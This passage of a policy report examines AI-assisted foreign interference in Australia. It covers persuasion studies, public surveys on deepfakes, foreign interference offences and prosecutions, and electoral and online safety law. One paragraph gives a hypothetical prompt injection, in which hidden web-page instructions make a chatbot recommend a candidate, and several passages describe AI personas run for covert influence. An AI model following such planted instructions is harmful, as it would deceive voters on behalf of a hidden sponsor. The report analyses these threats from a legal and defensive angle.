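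Compulsory voting may also make Australia more vulnerable, because it brings people who care little about politics to the polls. In the contest with expert humans, the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among the better informed. But people with no interest in politics are the least likely to discuss it with a stranger online. These experiments can't show which effect is larger in Australia, because they took place in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, where voting is voluntary.

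Preferential voting also makes the effect on an election result harder to calculate. Australians number the candidates for a lower house seat in order of preference, and when a candidate is eliminated, their votes pass to each voter's next choice. If an operation persuades 1,000 people to put an independent ahead of the Greens, and all of them still rank Labor above the Liberals, it doesn't affect a final count between Labor and the Liberals. The same 1,000 votes could decide the seat if they determined whether the independent or Labor reached the final count. A foreign power would need good local knowledge to tell these situations apart, which the operators who invented a Senate hearing in September lacked.

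Giving voters false instructions might be easier than changing their minds. A federal lower house ballot with only one box numbered doesn't count, so an official-looking video that told people to write a single "1" could lose a candidate votes.

### Doubting everything

An operation can damage democracy even if nobody believes its stories, by making people doubt what is true. This doesn't require a fake. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) explains that she had not. Politicians can more easily dismiss a real crowd as people become more aware that AI can fake one.

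Australians are worried about AI's effect on elections. For *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions*, Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,608 people just before the 2025 federal election campaign and in its first days, and 3,720 just after the vote. In the earlier survey, 44 per cent thought generative AI would make elections less fair, while about 11 per cent thought it would make them fairer. Three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned that it would help foreign powers to intervene. After the election, 27 per cent said that foreign groups had influenced the results often or very often, but none of the AI-assisted operations found in Australia comes close to being evidence for that belief.

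Among people who expected AI to harm elections, 68 per cent were satisfied with Australian democracy, compared with 78 per cent of everyone else. Biddle and colleagues describe this only as an association. Fear of AI may reduce people's faith in democracy, but people who already distrust the government may also expect the worst from a new technology.

Satisfaction with democracy rose from 64 per cent in October 2024 to 73 per cent in May 2025, and 78 per cent of people thought officials had often or very often counted the votes fairly. According to the University of Canberra (2025), trust in news also rose slightly that year. If deepfakes were reducing Australians' trust, other influences were raising it by more. However, these figures are more than a year old, and most of the AI operations found in Australia became known later.

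Other surveys cover deepfakes more directly, but their results are harder to interpret. Adobe's *Authenticity in Age of AI* (2025) found that deepfakes had made 26 per cent of Australians less likely to trust any political information online. A further 20 per cent relied more on traditional news, and 19 per cent checked facts more often, which seems healthy. Adobe sells software for making and labelling AI images, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. According to IT Brief Australia's *Australians concerned about AI deepfakes in elections* (2025), 77 per cent of the 1,010 people surveyed said they had seen more political deepfakes in the past three months. Only 12 per cent were confident they could recognise one, so some of what they counted was probably real.

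Park, Lee and McGuinness report a similar gap in *Misinformation was rife during the 2025 election*. In their survey, 60 per cent of adults said they had come across election misinformation in the fortnight before the vote, but only 41 per cent were confident they could check whether online information was true. These surveys are good evidence that Australians think fakes are common, but they don't reliably measure how many there were.

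### When a few people are enough

Average effects on voters are of little use in judging interference that targets a few people. If a foreign intelligence service used AI to approach 500 public servants and one agreed to help, the service would consider the operation a success, but researchers running a persuasion experiment would treat the same 0.2 per cent success rate as zero. The Iranian operators behind "Alice Johnson" got her two articles about Australia published by convincing the editors of two websites, without having to persuade Australian voters.

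Effects on small communities are just as hard to see in national figures. A survey of 3,600 adults would include about three people from a diaspora community of 20,000. If a foreign government used a deepfake to discredit the community's best-known dissident, and half the community stopped speaking to her, the national results would not change. Threats can also work without changing anyone's political views. A student who receives a fake but convincing recording of his mother in a police cell may leave a protest group while still fully agreeing with its aims.

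How much AI lowers the cost of interference is therefore a poor guide to its effect on national elections. It is a better guide to the harm when an intelligence service wants to befriend an official or isolate a dissident, because that harm could grow with the number of attempts, even if most fail. The harm would also be hard to measure, since a student who left out of fear is unlikely to tell a survey company why.

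## Do Australia's foreign interference laws reach AI-assisted operations?

The foreign interference offences that Parliament created in 2018 don't mention AI, but they cover operations that use it. Someone who secretly runs fake accounts for a foreign government commits the same crime whether a person or a model writes the posts. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the interference changed anyone's mind, so they avoid the measurement problems that researchers face. The more likely obstacles to prosecution are that nobody can prove which government is behind an operation, or that the people who run it live overseas.

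### What prosecutors have to prove

The offences are in Division 92 of the Criminal Code, which contains most serious federal crimes. In the Federal Register of Legislation's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026), which gives the law as of 18 February 2026, the main offence has four elements:

1. The person does something, such as publishing a post or paying a donor.
2. They do it for or with a foreign principal (a foreign government or a body tied to one), or a foreign principal directs, funds or supervises it.
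3. They intend to influence Australian politics or government, influence how someone uses an Australian democratic right, support a foreign principal's intelligence activities, or prejudice national security.
4. Some part of what they do is covert or deceptive, or involves a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces.

The maximum penalty for intentional foreign interference is 20 years in prison. Reckless foreign interference carries up to 15 years, and preparing for either offence carries up to 10. Under the Criminal Code, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk of causing one of these effects and take it without justification. A jury that doubts the accused intended to interfere can convict them of the reckless offence instead.

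A variant of the offence covers attempts to influence a particular person, and requires prosecutors to show that the accused hid the foreign link from that person. The donor in the Department of Home Affairs' example fits this variant, since the politician never learned who was behind the money.

The crime is broader in one respect than the department's definition of foreign interference, because it does not separately require harm when the person intends to influence politics. A foreign government that secretly paid Australians to campaign for a sensible policy would still be involving them in a crime.

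The Code's definition of deception also includes making a computer respond in a way that one has no authority to cause. If a foreign intelligence service planted hidden instructions on a web page to make a chatbot recommend the service's preferred candidate, that would probably count as deception even before any voter read the chatbot's answer.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an official at a foreign consulate pays a web designer in Adelaide $4,000 a month to run 200 AI personas that pose as Australians and attack AUKUS before an election. Now suppose the same government hires a contractor in another country to run the personas instead. Finally, suppose the owner of a Facebook page abroad, with no government involved, posts deepfakes of Australian politicians because angry readers bring in advertising money.

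| | Adelaide web designer | Overseas contractor | Overseas page owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs the personas | Runs the personas | Posts the deepfakes |
| Link to a foreign principal | Yes, the official's money and instructions | Yes, the contract | None |
| Intent or recklessness | Intends to influence voters | Intends to influence voters | Perhaps reckless about influencing voters |
| Covert or deceptive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
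| Foreign interference offence? | Yes | Probably, if some of the conduct counts as happening in Australia | No |
| Main obstacle | Proving who paid | Proving who paid, and making an arrest | The offence doesn't apply |

The web designer can't avoid liability by saying the software wrote the posts. An AI agent isn't a person and can't commit the offence, so a court would look at what he did and intended when he set it running. The agent might use a tactic he never expected, such as telling voters to number only one box. Prosecutors wouldn't need to prove he planned that tactic, because he already knew the personas were fake.

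He would do better to argue that he thought his client was a marketing firm. The section doesn't specify what he has to know about the foreign link, so the Code's general rule applies and recklessness is enough. He doesn't need to have a particular government in mind. He could be guilty if he suspected that a foreign government was paying and took the money anyway, but not if he had no idea.

Prosecutors have a simpler option if the official works for a foreign intelligence agency. Taking money from such an agency is a crime, with a maximum of 15 years in prison for someone who knows where the money comes from and 10 for someone who is reckless about it. Prosecutors would not need to prove the purpose of the posts, which could help if most of them were about football rather than politics.

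The contractor raises a harder legal question. The main offences in Division 92 have "category B" jurisdiction under the Code, which broadly covers conduct at least partly in Australia and conduct abroad by Australian citizens and residents. The contractor is neither, so prosecutors would have to show that some of the conduct took place in Australia. An electronic message sent from abroad to someone in Australia should count. It is less certain that a post counts if the contractor uploads it to a server in California and Australians read it later.

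Category B can also cover conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, but this probably wouldn't help prosecutors. The result has to be part of the offence, and prosecutors have to prove that the contractor intended to change voters' minds, not that the contractor succeeded. This makes a case easier to prove against someone in Adelaide but may make it harder to bring one against someone overseas. If a court took the narrow view of uploaded posts, there would be a gap in the law.

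Even on the broad view, a case would be hard to prove. Anthropic couldn't confirm who was paying the French agency it exposed. Australian police would need a contract, bank records or an informant, possibly in a country whose government was the client. They would then need that country, or one the contractor visited, to extradite the contractor, and a government is unlikely to extradite someone for work it ordered.

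A charge might still discourage the contractor from travelling, and it would publicly connect the operation with a foreign government. Police can arrest and charge a suspect without the Attorney-General's consent, but the case can't proceed towards trial until the Attorney-General consents in writing.

The page owner has no link to a foreign principal, since Meta, which may pay him, is a company and not a foreign government. The offence deliberately requires such a link. Without that requirement, any foreigner who misled Australians about politics, including a dishonest blogger in New Zealand, could face a long prison sentence. Election and platform rules are a more natural way to deal with the page owner.

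The page owner's position would change if a foreign government rented the page, because the sponsored post would then have a foreign principal behind it. The owner would be guilty if he knew this or was reckless about it. If the client had convincingly posed as an advertising agency, only the client would be guilty. The law already covers this arrangement, although the payment would be hard to find.

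Some state operations might fall outside the offence because their content has no obvious link to Australian politics. Even if the Chinese government ran the fake accounts that praise life in China, prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone who invented, for example, a happy jogger in Chengdu intended to influence Australian politics.

### What the prosecutions show

Police have so far mostly charged people who, like the Adelaide web designer, lived in Australia or came back to it. None of the six foreign interference prosecutions described here is about AI-made content or about posts meant to persuade the public.

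Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne man, was the first person convicted under Australia's foreign interference laws. According to AAP's *First person jailed under foreign interference laws*, members of the Vietnamese, Cambodian and Lao communities gave more than $37,000 to a hospital early in the pandemic, believing it was just a charitable donation. Acting for the Chinese Communist Party, Duong used the presentation of a novelty cheque to get closer to a federal minister he thought would become prime minister. The Australian Federal Police's *First sentence for foreign interference handed down* (2024) describes this as part of a longer-term plan to pursue a foreign government's objectives. On 29 February 2024, a judge sentenced him to two years and nine months in prison for preparing for a foreign interference offence.

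Alexander Csergo's case is closer to what Wong described, because it began with a deceptive approach online. Csergo, an Australian consultant, was living in China in November 2021 when a woman claiming to be from a Chinese think tank contacted him on LinkedIn. Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026) reports that he later met two suspected Chinese agents, whom he knew as Ken and Evelyn, in empty cafes in Shanghai. He exchanged thousands of WeChat messages with them and took envelopes of cash for his reports. When he returned to Sydney in 2023, he brought a "shopping list" of subjects Ken wanted him to research.

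A jury found him guilty of reckless foreign interference in March 2026. According to AP's *Australian jury convicts Sydney business consultant over deals with suspected Chinese spies* (2026), the jury found that he should have suspected the pair were spies, but this wording makes the offence sound more like carelessness than it is. In September the judge, Craig Smith, sentenced him to three years and six months in prison, with parole possible from October because he had already served time. He was the second person convicted under the 2018 foreign interference laws, and the first sentenced for the reckless offence.

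Csergo's reports were poor. According to Country News' *Spiral from LinkedIn to jail time for China spy asset*, he plagiarised public material and falsely claimed to have interviewed people including former prime minister Kevin Rudd. A chatbot could now produce something similar in minutes. The information was worthless, but the jury accepted that the relationship with Csergo was valuable to the spies. AI could replace his writing much more easily than it could replace an Australian with contacts in Sydney who was willing to take their money.

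The judge's remarks also suggest how AI could make prosecutions harder. He found that prosecutors hadn't proved Csergo was reckless from the moment he read the first message, because spotting Chinese intelligence officers on LinkedIn "requires training on what to look for". But he found that between May and December 2022 Csergo knew whom he was helping. If AI makes the first approach more convincing, recruits may take longer to recognise the risk, leaving prosecutors with less of their conduct to rely on.

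Police have also charged three Chinese nationals over Guan Yin Citta, a Buddhist association that China has banned. The Australian Federal Police (2025) allege that a Public Security Bureau in China told one of them, a permanent resident of Australia, to secretly gather information about the association's Canberra branch. She appeared in court in August 2025. Police arrested the other two in February 2026, and the Australian Federal Police (2026) described them as the fourth and fifth people charged with foreign interference offences under the 2018 laws.

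Documents tendered in court allege that a Chinese official asked the woman to "infiltrate the enemy's inner circle". According to Shepparton News, they also allege that she had one of her co-accused scrape information from the association's website, local news sites and social media. Software can collect such information quickly, so AI would be more useful here than in Duong's case. Somebody still had to join the group, and the woman allegedly suggested that the other co-accused say she wanted to learn about its practice. After the February arrests, all three were on bail and the woman had pleaded not guilty. China's foreign ministry objected to the disruption of normal exchanges "under the pretext of 'foreign interference'".

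In the newest case, from August 2026, police charged Vladimir Teslov, a dual Russian-Australian citizen, with attempted intentional foreign interference, according to Kyiv Independent's *Australia charges man over alleged Russian intelligence plot*. They allege that he joined Ukraine's military and tried to pass information about it to people he believed were linked to Russian intelligence. The federal police commissioner, Krissy Barrett, says in The Nightly's *Australian dual citizen charged over alleged Russian intelligence plot* that parts of the alleged offending took place in Australia and parts offshore. Teslov faces up to 20 years in prison.

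Csergo did much of his work in Shanghai, and the Australian Federal Police's *Australian man charged with foreign interference* (2023) noted that he normally lived overseas. Australia can therefore punish conduct abroad, at least by a citizen police can arrest. Neither his case nor Teslov's tests whether it can punish a foreign contractor who never visits Australia.

Internazionale's *Russian-Australian arrested for attempting to spy on Ukraine military* (2026) reports that an Australian task force charged eight people with espionage or foreign interference between 2020 and August 2026. Two foreign interference convictions in eight years seem few given ASIO's warnings of extreme levels of interference. The number alone doesn't show that the law is failing, because ASIO can warn a target or the government can expel a diplomat without a trial. But courts have had few chances to settle how the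 offences apply, and apparently none involving AI personas.

### A register for people who don't hide

Parliament created the foreign influence register in 2018 to make open influence more visible. PJCIS (2024), the parliamentary committee on intelligence and security, explains that people and organisations have to register if they do certain things on behalf of a foreign principal (a foreign government or political party, or a related organisation or individual). These activities include lobbying, communicating with the public and spending money to influence Australian politics or government. Former cabinet ministers and some recent senior officials have extra obligations, while some charities and foreign government employees are exempt.

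A public relations firm that runs an advertising campaign for a foreign government would normally have to register, even if it used AI to write every advertisement. The web designer in Adelaide who operates 200 fake Australian personas would have to register too, but he is very unlikely to do so. The register therefore relies on people like him to come forward, unless officials find them by other means.

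The committee wrote in the Parliament of Australia's *Committee comment* that the scheme had "failed to achieve its intended purpose with little of consequence apparent", despite placing a heavy burden on the people who complied. It wanted the register to show influence by friendly countries such as India, as well as by Russia and Iran.

The government agreed that the register had failed. The Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security report* promises substantial reform. It sets aside $2.1 million for the legislative work, out of $71.6 million over four years to counter foreign interference and espionage. The government accepts that officials should be able to register someone who ought to have signed up but hasn't, after giving them a chance to respond. It also accepts in principle that the scheme should better reflect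 the different ways a foreign government can control a company.

Those changes could help against companies that sell AI-assisted influence. If a Melbourne marketing firm were running personas for a foreign government through a chain of subsidiaries, officials could publish the connection without waiting for a criminal trial. But they would first need to trace the subsidiaries and identify the client, which is the same attribution problem prosecutors face.

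### How broad should the offences be?

Civil liberties objections mostly concern people who are not foreign agents in any ordinary sense. For example, an Australian environmental group might plan a climate campaign with a Pacific island government and keep it confidential until launch day. The group would be working with a foreign principal to influence Australian policy, and part of its conduct would arguably be covert. On a literal reading of the law, its staff could face up to 20 years in prison. A prosecution seems very unlikely, but campaigners have to rely on officials' good sense to avoid one.

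Journalists have a similar problem, since they routinely keep sources and unfinished stories secret. Jake Blight, who reviews security laws as the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), recommended making clear that ordinary journalistic confidentiality doesn't bring a reporter's work within the foreign interference offences. The INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression* also criticises offences that punish people for "preparing to prepare", and recommends repealing the offence of preparing for foreign interference.

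That recommendation has a drawback, because Duong went to prison for preparing for foreign interference. It could also matter for AI-assisted operations. If an AI company spots an influence operation at the planning stage, the people behind it may be guilty only of preparation. The law of attempt would still cover someone who had gone beyond preparation, such as an operator caught uploading the first posts. Blight's objection is about how early criminal liability should begin, and AI doesn't make a half-formed plan any more blameworthy than it was in 2018.

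INSLM's *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026), the summary of the report that the Attorney-General tabled on 23 July, makes 20 recommendations on these and related offences. It finds that most of the offences are still necessary but that parts of the law are too complex, too broad or redundant. LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press* reports Blight's verdict that the system is "over-built". The Strategist's *2018 offences should be retained in a new age of espionage* (2025) argued for keeping and refining the laws because the threat was growing. The two positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since both favour keeping most of the offences.

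The prosecutions could also make Chinese Australians wary of joining a community association with consular contacts, even if nobody there has done anything wrong. Five of the six foreign interference defendants discussed here allegedly acted for China or have been convicted of doing so, though this may simply reflect who is interfering. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes Australian policy as aimed at conduct rather than any nationality, and says the policy should limit damage to social cohesion and legitimate civic activity.

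The government generally answers with its usual distinction between open influence and hidden interference. Simon Newnham, a deputy secretary of the Attorney-General's Department, made this distinction to the committee when defending the register, as the Parliament of Australia's *Scheme establishment and operation* records. The same reasoning supports the offences. It is a good answer to someone who hides a foreign paymaster, but a weaker one to a journalist protecting a source.

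The government has made one clear concession, again on the register. After three High Court judges commented in 2021 on how widely the scheme defines acting "on behalf of" a foreign principal, the government agreed to limit this to people who knew, or should reasonably have known, that their activities would benefit the foreign principal. For the criminal offences, the need for the Attorney-General's written consent offers some protection against an absurd prosecution, as does the defence for conduct that another federal law authorises. Neither would do much to reassure a campaigner deciding whether to answer a foreign diplomat's email. ThreatCluster's *Australia Strengthens Foreign Interference Laws Amid Security Concerns* reports that the government was considering Blight's recommendations and that the Law Council of Australia supported them.

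Blight recommends a new offence of coerced repatriation to cover threats against people in Australia that the existing offences may not cover. In a case like the ten-year pursuit that Burgess described, prosecutors could prove the threats but struggle to prove that the regime intended to influence the man's political rights or Australia's security. Under the proposed offence, they could focus on the pressure to leave, whether it came through a phone call or a deepfake.

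He also recommends higher penalties for any serious federal crime committed for a foreign principal. These penalties could apply to a hacker who uses AI to break into a dissident's email. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the hacker wanted to influence politics, but they would still have to prove who ordered the hack.

By February 2026, the Criminal Code's provisions on control orders, which restrict a person's activities without a criminal conviction, had been extended to cover state terrorist acts and state sponsors of terrorism. These changes address attacks like the arson that Iran directed in 2024, not fake personas. The government announced further changes to the criminal law in November 2026, around the time of Wong's speech.

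## What do election and online safety laws do about deepfakes and disinformation?

Federal election law doesn't prohibit most political deepfakes. The Commonwealth Electoral Act doesn't forbid someone overseas from making a fake video of an Australian candidate promising to close a hospital, although the criminal offences may apply if a foreign government is behind it. Parliament passed a strong online safety law the day after Wong's speech, but disinformation isn't one of the harms it requires platforms to prevent. This is a large gap, because a court can fine a platform that does business in Australia much more easily than an author in Hanoi or Tehran.

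### What the Electoral Act forbids

During a federal election, section 329 of the Act forbids anyone to publish material that is likely to mislead a voter about "the casting of a vote". In 1981 the High Court read an earlier version of that phrase narrowly, so the rule covers the act of recording a vote but not the political judgement behind it. A fake video of an electoral official telling people to number only one box would break the rule, but the fake hospital video would not, even if it changed far more votes.

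The rule also applies only from the issue of the writs, the documents that formally start an election, until voting ends. The Vietnamese and Sri Lankan pages that researchers found in 2026 posted mostly outside any federal campaign, when even false claims about ballot papers would not have broken the rule.

The Act also requires paid election advertisements, and other election material from parties and candidates, to name the person who authorised them. Private individuals generally don't have to add a name to unpaid posts. A foreign intelligence service that bought a Facebook advertisement against Labor would therefore have to name the person who authorised it, but its 200 fake personas could post the same message for free without doing so.

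Parties and candidates can't accept foreign donations above a small threshold, and since 2022 the Act has also restricted foreign campaigners' spending on federal elections. These rules are more useful against a foreign government that tries to buy influence under its own name than against the covert donor in the Department of Home Affairs' example, who is in Australia and passes the money off as his own. They also matter less as AI makes content cheaper, because an operation that relies on free posts may spend too little for anyone to notice.

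The AEC has no power to decide whether a candidate's claims are true, and it has long been reluctant to do so because losing parties would accuse it of bias. In October 2026 Jeff Pope, speaking for the AEC, warned that AI was boosting misinformation and making democracy harder to protect. According to The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026), he doesn't think he is solely responsible for fixing the problem. Under present law, he is right. A candidate can sue for defamation over a damaging deepfake, but she would first have to find out who made it, and the election would probably be over before the case reached court.

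### South Australia's stricter rules

In South Australia, section 113 of the Electoral Act 1985 makes it an offence to publish an election advertisement containing a statement of fact that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. The claim "Labor closed the hospital" could break this law if it were false. Opinions and predictions, such as "Labor would be a disaster for the hospital", are exempt. The state's electoral commissioner can ask the advertiser to withdraw the advertisement and publish a correction, and can go to court if the advertiser refuses.

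The state has since added a deepfake rule that broadly bars campaigns from putting an AI-made imitation of a real person in an election advertisement without that person's consent. Consent is much easier to check than truth. To judge the hospital video under section 113, an official has to find out what the candidate has said about hospitals and whether the video misrepresents it, while under the deepfake rule the official only has to ask her whether she agreed to the imitation.

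Both rules work best against local parties, which are based in Adelaide and have reputations to protect, while a Vietnamese page owner has no reason to publish a correction. The rules also cover only state elections, and an ordinary post by a fake persona may not count as an advertisement.

The New South Wales parliament debated truth in political advertising on 12 November 2026, after more than 31,000 residents signed a petition to ban misleading advertisements, according to The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026).

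The federal government proposed a similar law in November 2024. Its Electoral Communications bill would have prohibited people from authorising inaccurate and misleading election material, and required labels on material modified with AI or other digital technology. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2025 election. Foreign operators would probably have ignored the labelling rule, and the response to the "Australia Speaks" videos suggests that labels don't always work.

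### The bill the government withdrew

The Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation bill was the most ambitious attempt to deal with false content online. The government introduced it in September 2024, and the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, abandoned it on 24 November, two years before Wong's speech.

The bill would have made large platforms assess the risks of misinformation and disinformation on their services and publish how they dealt with them. The media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, could have demanded records, approved industry codes and imposed its own standards if the codes failed. The maximum fine would have been 5 per cent of a company's global turnover.

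Under the bill, content would have counted as misinformation only if it was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to contribute to serious harm. The listed harms included harm to public health and to the integrity of an election. Disinformation had to meet the same test and also involve either an apparent intent to deceive or "inauthentic behaviour", such as coordinated fake accounts. The bill exempted professional news, satire and reasonable academic, artistic and religious work.

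The Coalition, the Greens and enough independent senators to defeat the bill opposed it, for different reasons. The Coalition called it censorship and complained that it protected journalists' errors but not those of ordinary citizens. Churches and some lawyers thought the definitions were so loose that platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid a fine. The Greens, by contrast, said the bill did too little about the technology companies' business model and exempted powerful media owners.

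Most of the free speech objections were about Australians who are sincerely wrong, for example about a vaccine. They are much weaker when the posts come from 5,000 automated accounts posing as people who don't exist. The bill reflected this difference, since the regulator's codes and standards could require platforms to take content down only when it was disinformation involving inauthentic behaviour. The regulator would not have had to show that any government was behind the accounts, let alone which one, and showing that is what makes criminal cases so hard.

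A narrower bill about coordinated fake accounts would have been easier to defend, and might have kept the most useful part. Without such a bill, Australia was left with a voluntary industry code, and removal from it has little effect on a company beyond some embarrassment. The industry group that runs the code had already removed X in 2023, after X left Australians without a way to report false election content during the referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament.

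### The implied freedom of political communication

The High Court has found that Australia's constitution implies a freedom to communicate about politics, although it has no general guarantee of free speech. The constitution requires the people to directly choose their members of parliament, and the court reasoned that they can't choose properly without this freedom. In 1992 the court used the implied freedom to strike down a federal law that banned most political advertising on radio and television during elections.

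A law can burden the freedom of political communication and still be valid if its purpose is compatible with representative government and the law is proportionate to that purpose. To decide whether it is proportionate, most of the court's judges ask whether the law is suited to its purpose, whether an obvious and less restrictive alternative would work as well, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit too heavily to be justified.

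A law against publishing any AI-made image of a politician would serve a legitimate purpose, protecting voters from deception, but it would also ban an obvious cartoon of Anthony Albanese riding a kangaroo. A law limited to realistic fakes, with an exception for satire, would protect voters about as well, so the broader law would probably fail a constitutional challenge, while the narrower one would have a good chance of surviving.

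South Australia's advertising law survived a challenge in the state's Supreme Court in 1995, which suggests that a carefully written truth law can be valid. But the High Court has never ruled on it, and a federal law covering every Facebook post would be a far heavier burden than one covering advertisements in a state election.

An Iranian propagandist could benefit from an Australian constitutional freedom because it limits what Parliament can do and is not a personal right of the speaker. A court therefore considers a law's effect on political communication in Australia. Voters may have good reason to hear from foreigners, for instance about a war in the speaker's own country.

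Laws against hiding a foreign sponsor are easier to defend in court. In 2021 a majority of the High Court upheld the foreign influence register against a challenge by LibertyWorks, a conservative think tank that had organised a conference with an American group. People who register can still say what they like, as long as the public can find out whom they are working for. A disinformation law would be more likely to survive if Parliament aimed it at concealment rather than falsehood.

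### Two inquiries and no new electoral law

A Senate committee finished an inquiry into AI in November 2024. The first of the 13 recommendations in its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) was a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI. The government did not respond until 1 April 2026, when it chose to build on existing laws instead (Australian Government, 2026). It said it would consider changing electoral law once the parliamentary committee on electoral matters had finished its inquiry into the 2025 election. In the meantime, it pointed to the AEC's "Stop and Consider" advertising campaign and promised a national media literacy strategy.

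According to the response, the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce also concluded that AI did not interfere with the running of the 2025 election and probably did not affect Australians' trust in the result. This finding does not rule out other harm, since a deepfake can reduce a candidate's vote without delaying polling or making anyone doubt the count. It also predates most of the known AI-assisted operations.

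The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported on the day of Wong's speech. Both houses had set it up on 20 August 2026, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Three months later it made more than 40 recommendations, ranging from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. They include action on political deepfakes and protection for people's likenesses, The Point reported that afternoon. The government doesn't have to act on the report, but technology executives mostly called it a solid start if the government does, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*.

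A rule on political deepfakes would protect voters from deception and would probably apply mainly around elections, while a right over one's likeness would protect anyone whose face or voice is copied, at any time. Australians have no general legal right to control their own image, so Pauline Hanson or Peta Credlin has to rely on defamation law or a platform's own rules when a stranger makes a deepfake of her. With a right over her likeness, she could demand that the deepfake be removed without proving that it damaged her reputation.

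Neither reform would cover much of what researchers found in 2026. The young women in the "Inside Australia" videos don't exist, so nobody could complain that the operators had stolen their faces. "Alice Johnson" doesn't exist either. Anyone could have typed the fake Albanese quote about Credlin without AI.

### What the digital duty of care requires

Unlike the AI committee's recommendations, which were only advice, the online safety law is binding. The government reached a deal with the Greens on 24 November, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026), and Parliament passed the law the next day. It replaces the existing industry codes with a "digital duty of care", a general duty on online services to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, enforces the law.

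The bill requires a service to ensure "a safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main obligations: platforms must find and reduce risks from harmful content, write a risk assessment every year, and protect under-18s from pornography and from material about suicide and eating disorders. Users can opt out of feeds selected by an algorithm.

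The penalties grew during the bill's passage. In mid-November, National Secular Lobby's *FACT-CHECK* (2026) put the maximum penalty for a company at about $109 million. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the final law allows fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue and lets users sue. A company with global revenue of US$200 billion could be fined up to US$10 billion.

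The size of the fine matters only if the duty covers the content. For adults, the duty covers "seriously harmful" material and conduct, which the bill defines with a closed list. In the September 2026 draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), that list includes child sexual abuse, threats of violence, serious harassment, encouragement of self-harm and support for terrorism. The list doesn't include disinformation or election interference, and Smalley's summary of the law as passed doesn't mention them either.

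Some foreign interference would still fall within the duty. If a regime's agents used Instagram to threaten to kill a dissident in Perth, Meta would have to take reasonable steps against such threats, whoever sent them. The same applies to a campaign of serious harassment. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) lists deepfake nudes among the harms, so the duty would also cover one that foreign agents made to disgrace a candidate. It would not cover an equally convincing fake video of her taking a bribe.

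The September draft could have gone further because it let the communications minister add new kinds of harmful material without a vote in Parliament. A minister could perhaps have used that power to add foreign disinformation during a crisis. The Coalition objected, arguing in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that protecting children should not give politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech and political debate. The government removed the power before introducing the bill, so only Parliament can now extend the list of harmful material. This was probably the right decision, since a minister who can define harmful speech during a crisis can also do it before an election, but it means the law can't adapt quickly.

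The annual risk assessments might cover harms that are not on the list. The law firm Mallesons noticed that the draft required services to identify "all reasonably foreseeable risks", including those covered by the duty, which implies that there are others, and asked in *Digital duty of care* what they might be. Foreign manipulation of an election could be one, since it is certainly foreseeable.

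In an analysis for UTS (2026), law researcher Michael Davis found little in the draft to suggest that the duty would extend in practice to democracy or electoral integrity. He contrasts the draft with the European Union's Digital Services Act, in which such risks are central. Davis has the stronger argument, because a platform has little reason to spend money on a risk that the regulator can't easily punish it for ignoring. The regulator could still ask platforms about the risk, and a written answer would give Australians more information than they get now.

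Two lesser-known parts of the law may be more useful against foreign operations. The September draft covered services that let users generate material with AI and share it online, so the duty could apply to the makers of AI tools as well as to social networks. It would not affect an operator who runs an open-weight model at home. The bill that the Senate committee examined in November also included a scheme to give approved researchers access to platforms' data. Researchers and journalists exposed most of the pages described in this report using little more than Facebook's public information. With account records, they could find such networks sooner, if the officials who run the scheme count the study of foreign deception as online safety research.

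### Rules that could reach someone overseas

These laws pose little threat to people who create deepfakes or disinformation abroad. They can slow a foreign operation only through people or companies the law can reach, usually a platform, an advertiser or a helper in Australia.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Likely effect on authors overseas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading people about how to vote | In force | False voting instructions during a federal election | Some, if platforms remove the material quickly |
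| Authorisation and foreign money rules | In force | Paid advertisements, donations, campaign spending | Some, but free posts avoid them |
| South Australia's advertising and deepfake rules | In force | False or faked advertisements in state elections | Little |
| Misinformation and disinformation bill | Withdrawn in 2024 | Seriously harmful falsehoods, coordinated fake accounts | Would probably have had the most |
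| Protection for likenesses | Recommended in 2026 | Deepfakes of real people | Depends on whether platforms have to act |
| Digital duty of care | Passed in 2026 | A closed list of serious harms | Strong against threats, weak against disinformation |

The opt-out from algorithmic feeds might help a little more than it appears to. Foreign-run pages with few followers depend on Facebook to recommend their posts to strangers, so they can't reach users who see only accounts they chose to follow. But people who opt out are likely to be more careful than average, and the opt-out wouldn't block "Team Pauline Hanson" for the tens of thousands who chose to follow it.

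None of the rules in the table would have stopped the Iranian operation that invented Alice Johnson. Its operators published no voting instructions, copied no real person's face, and persuaded genuine websites to carry the articles. The withdrawn bill might not have stopped it either, because it exempted professional news.

For now, the platforms' own rules are a greater threat to foreign-run pages than Australian law is. Meta removed 13 of the Vietnamese pages in 2026, although none of these laws required it to. It could stop removing such pages next year, and the eSafety Commissioner would have little basis for a fine unless the pages involved one of the listed harms.

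## Which agencies detect and stop interference, and what have they said about AI?

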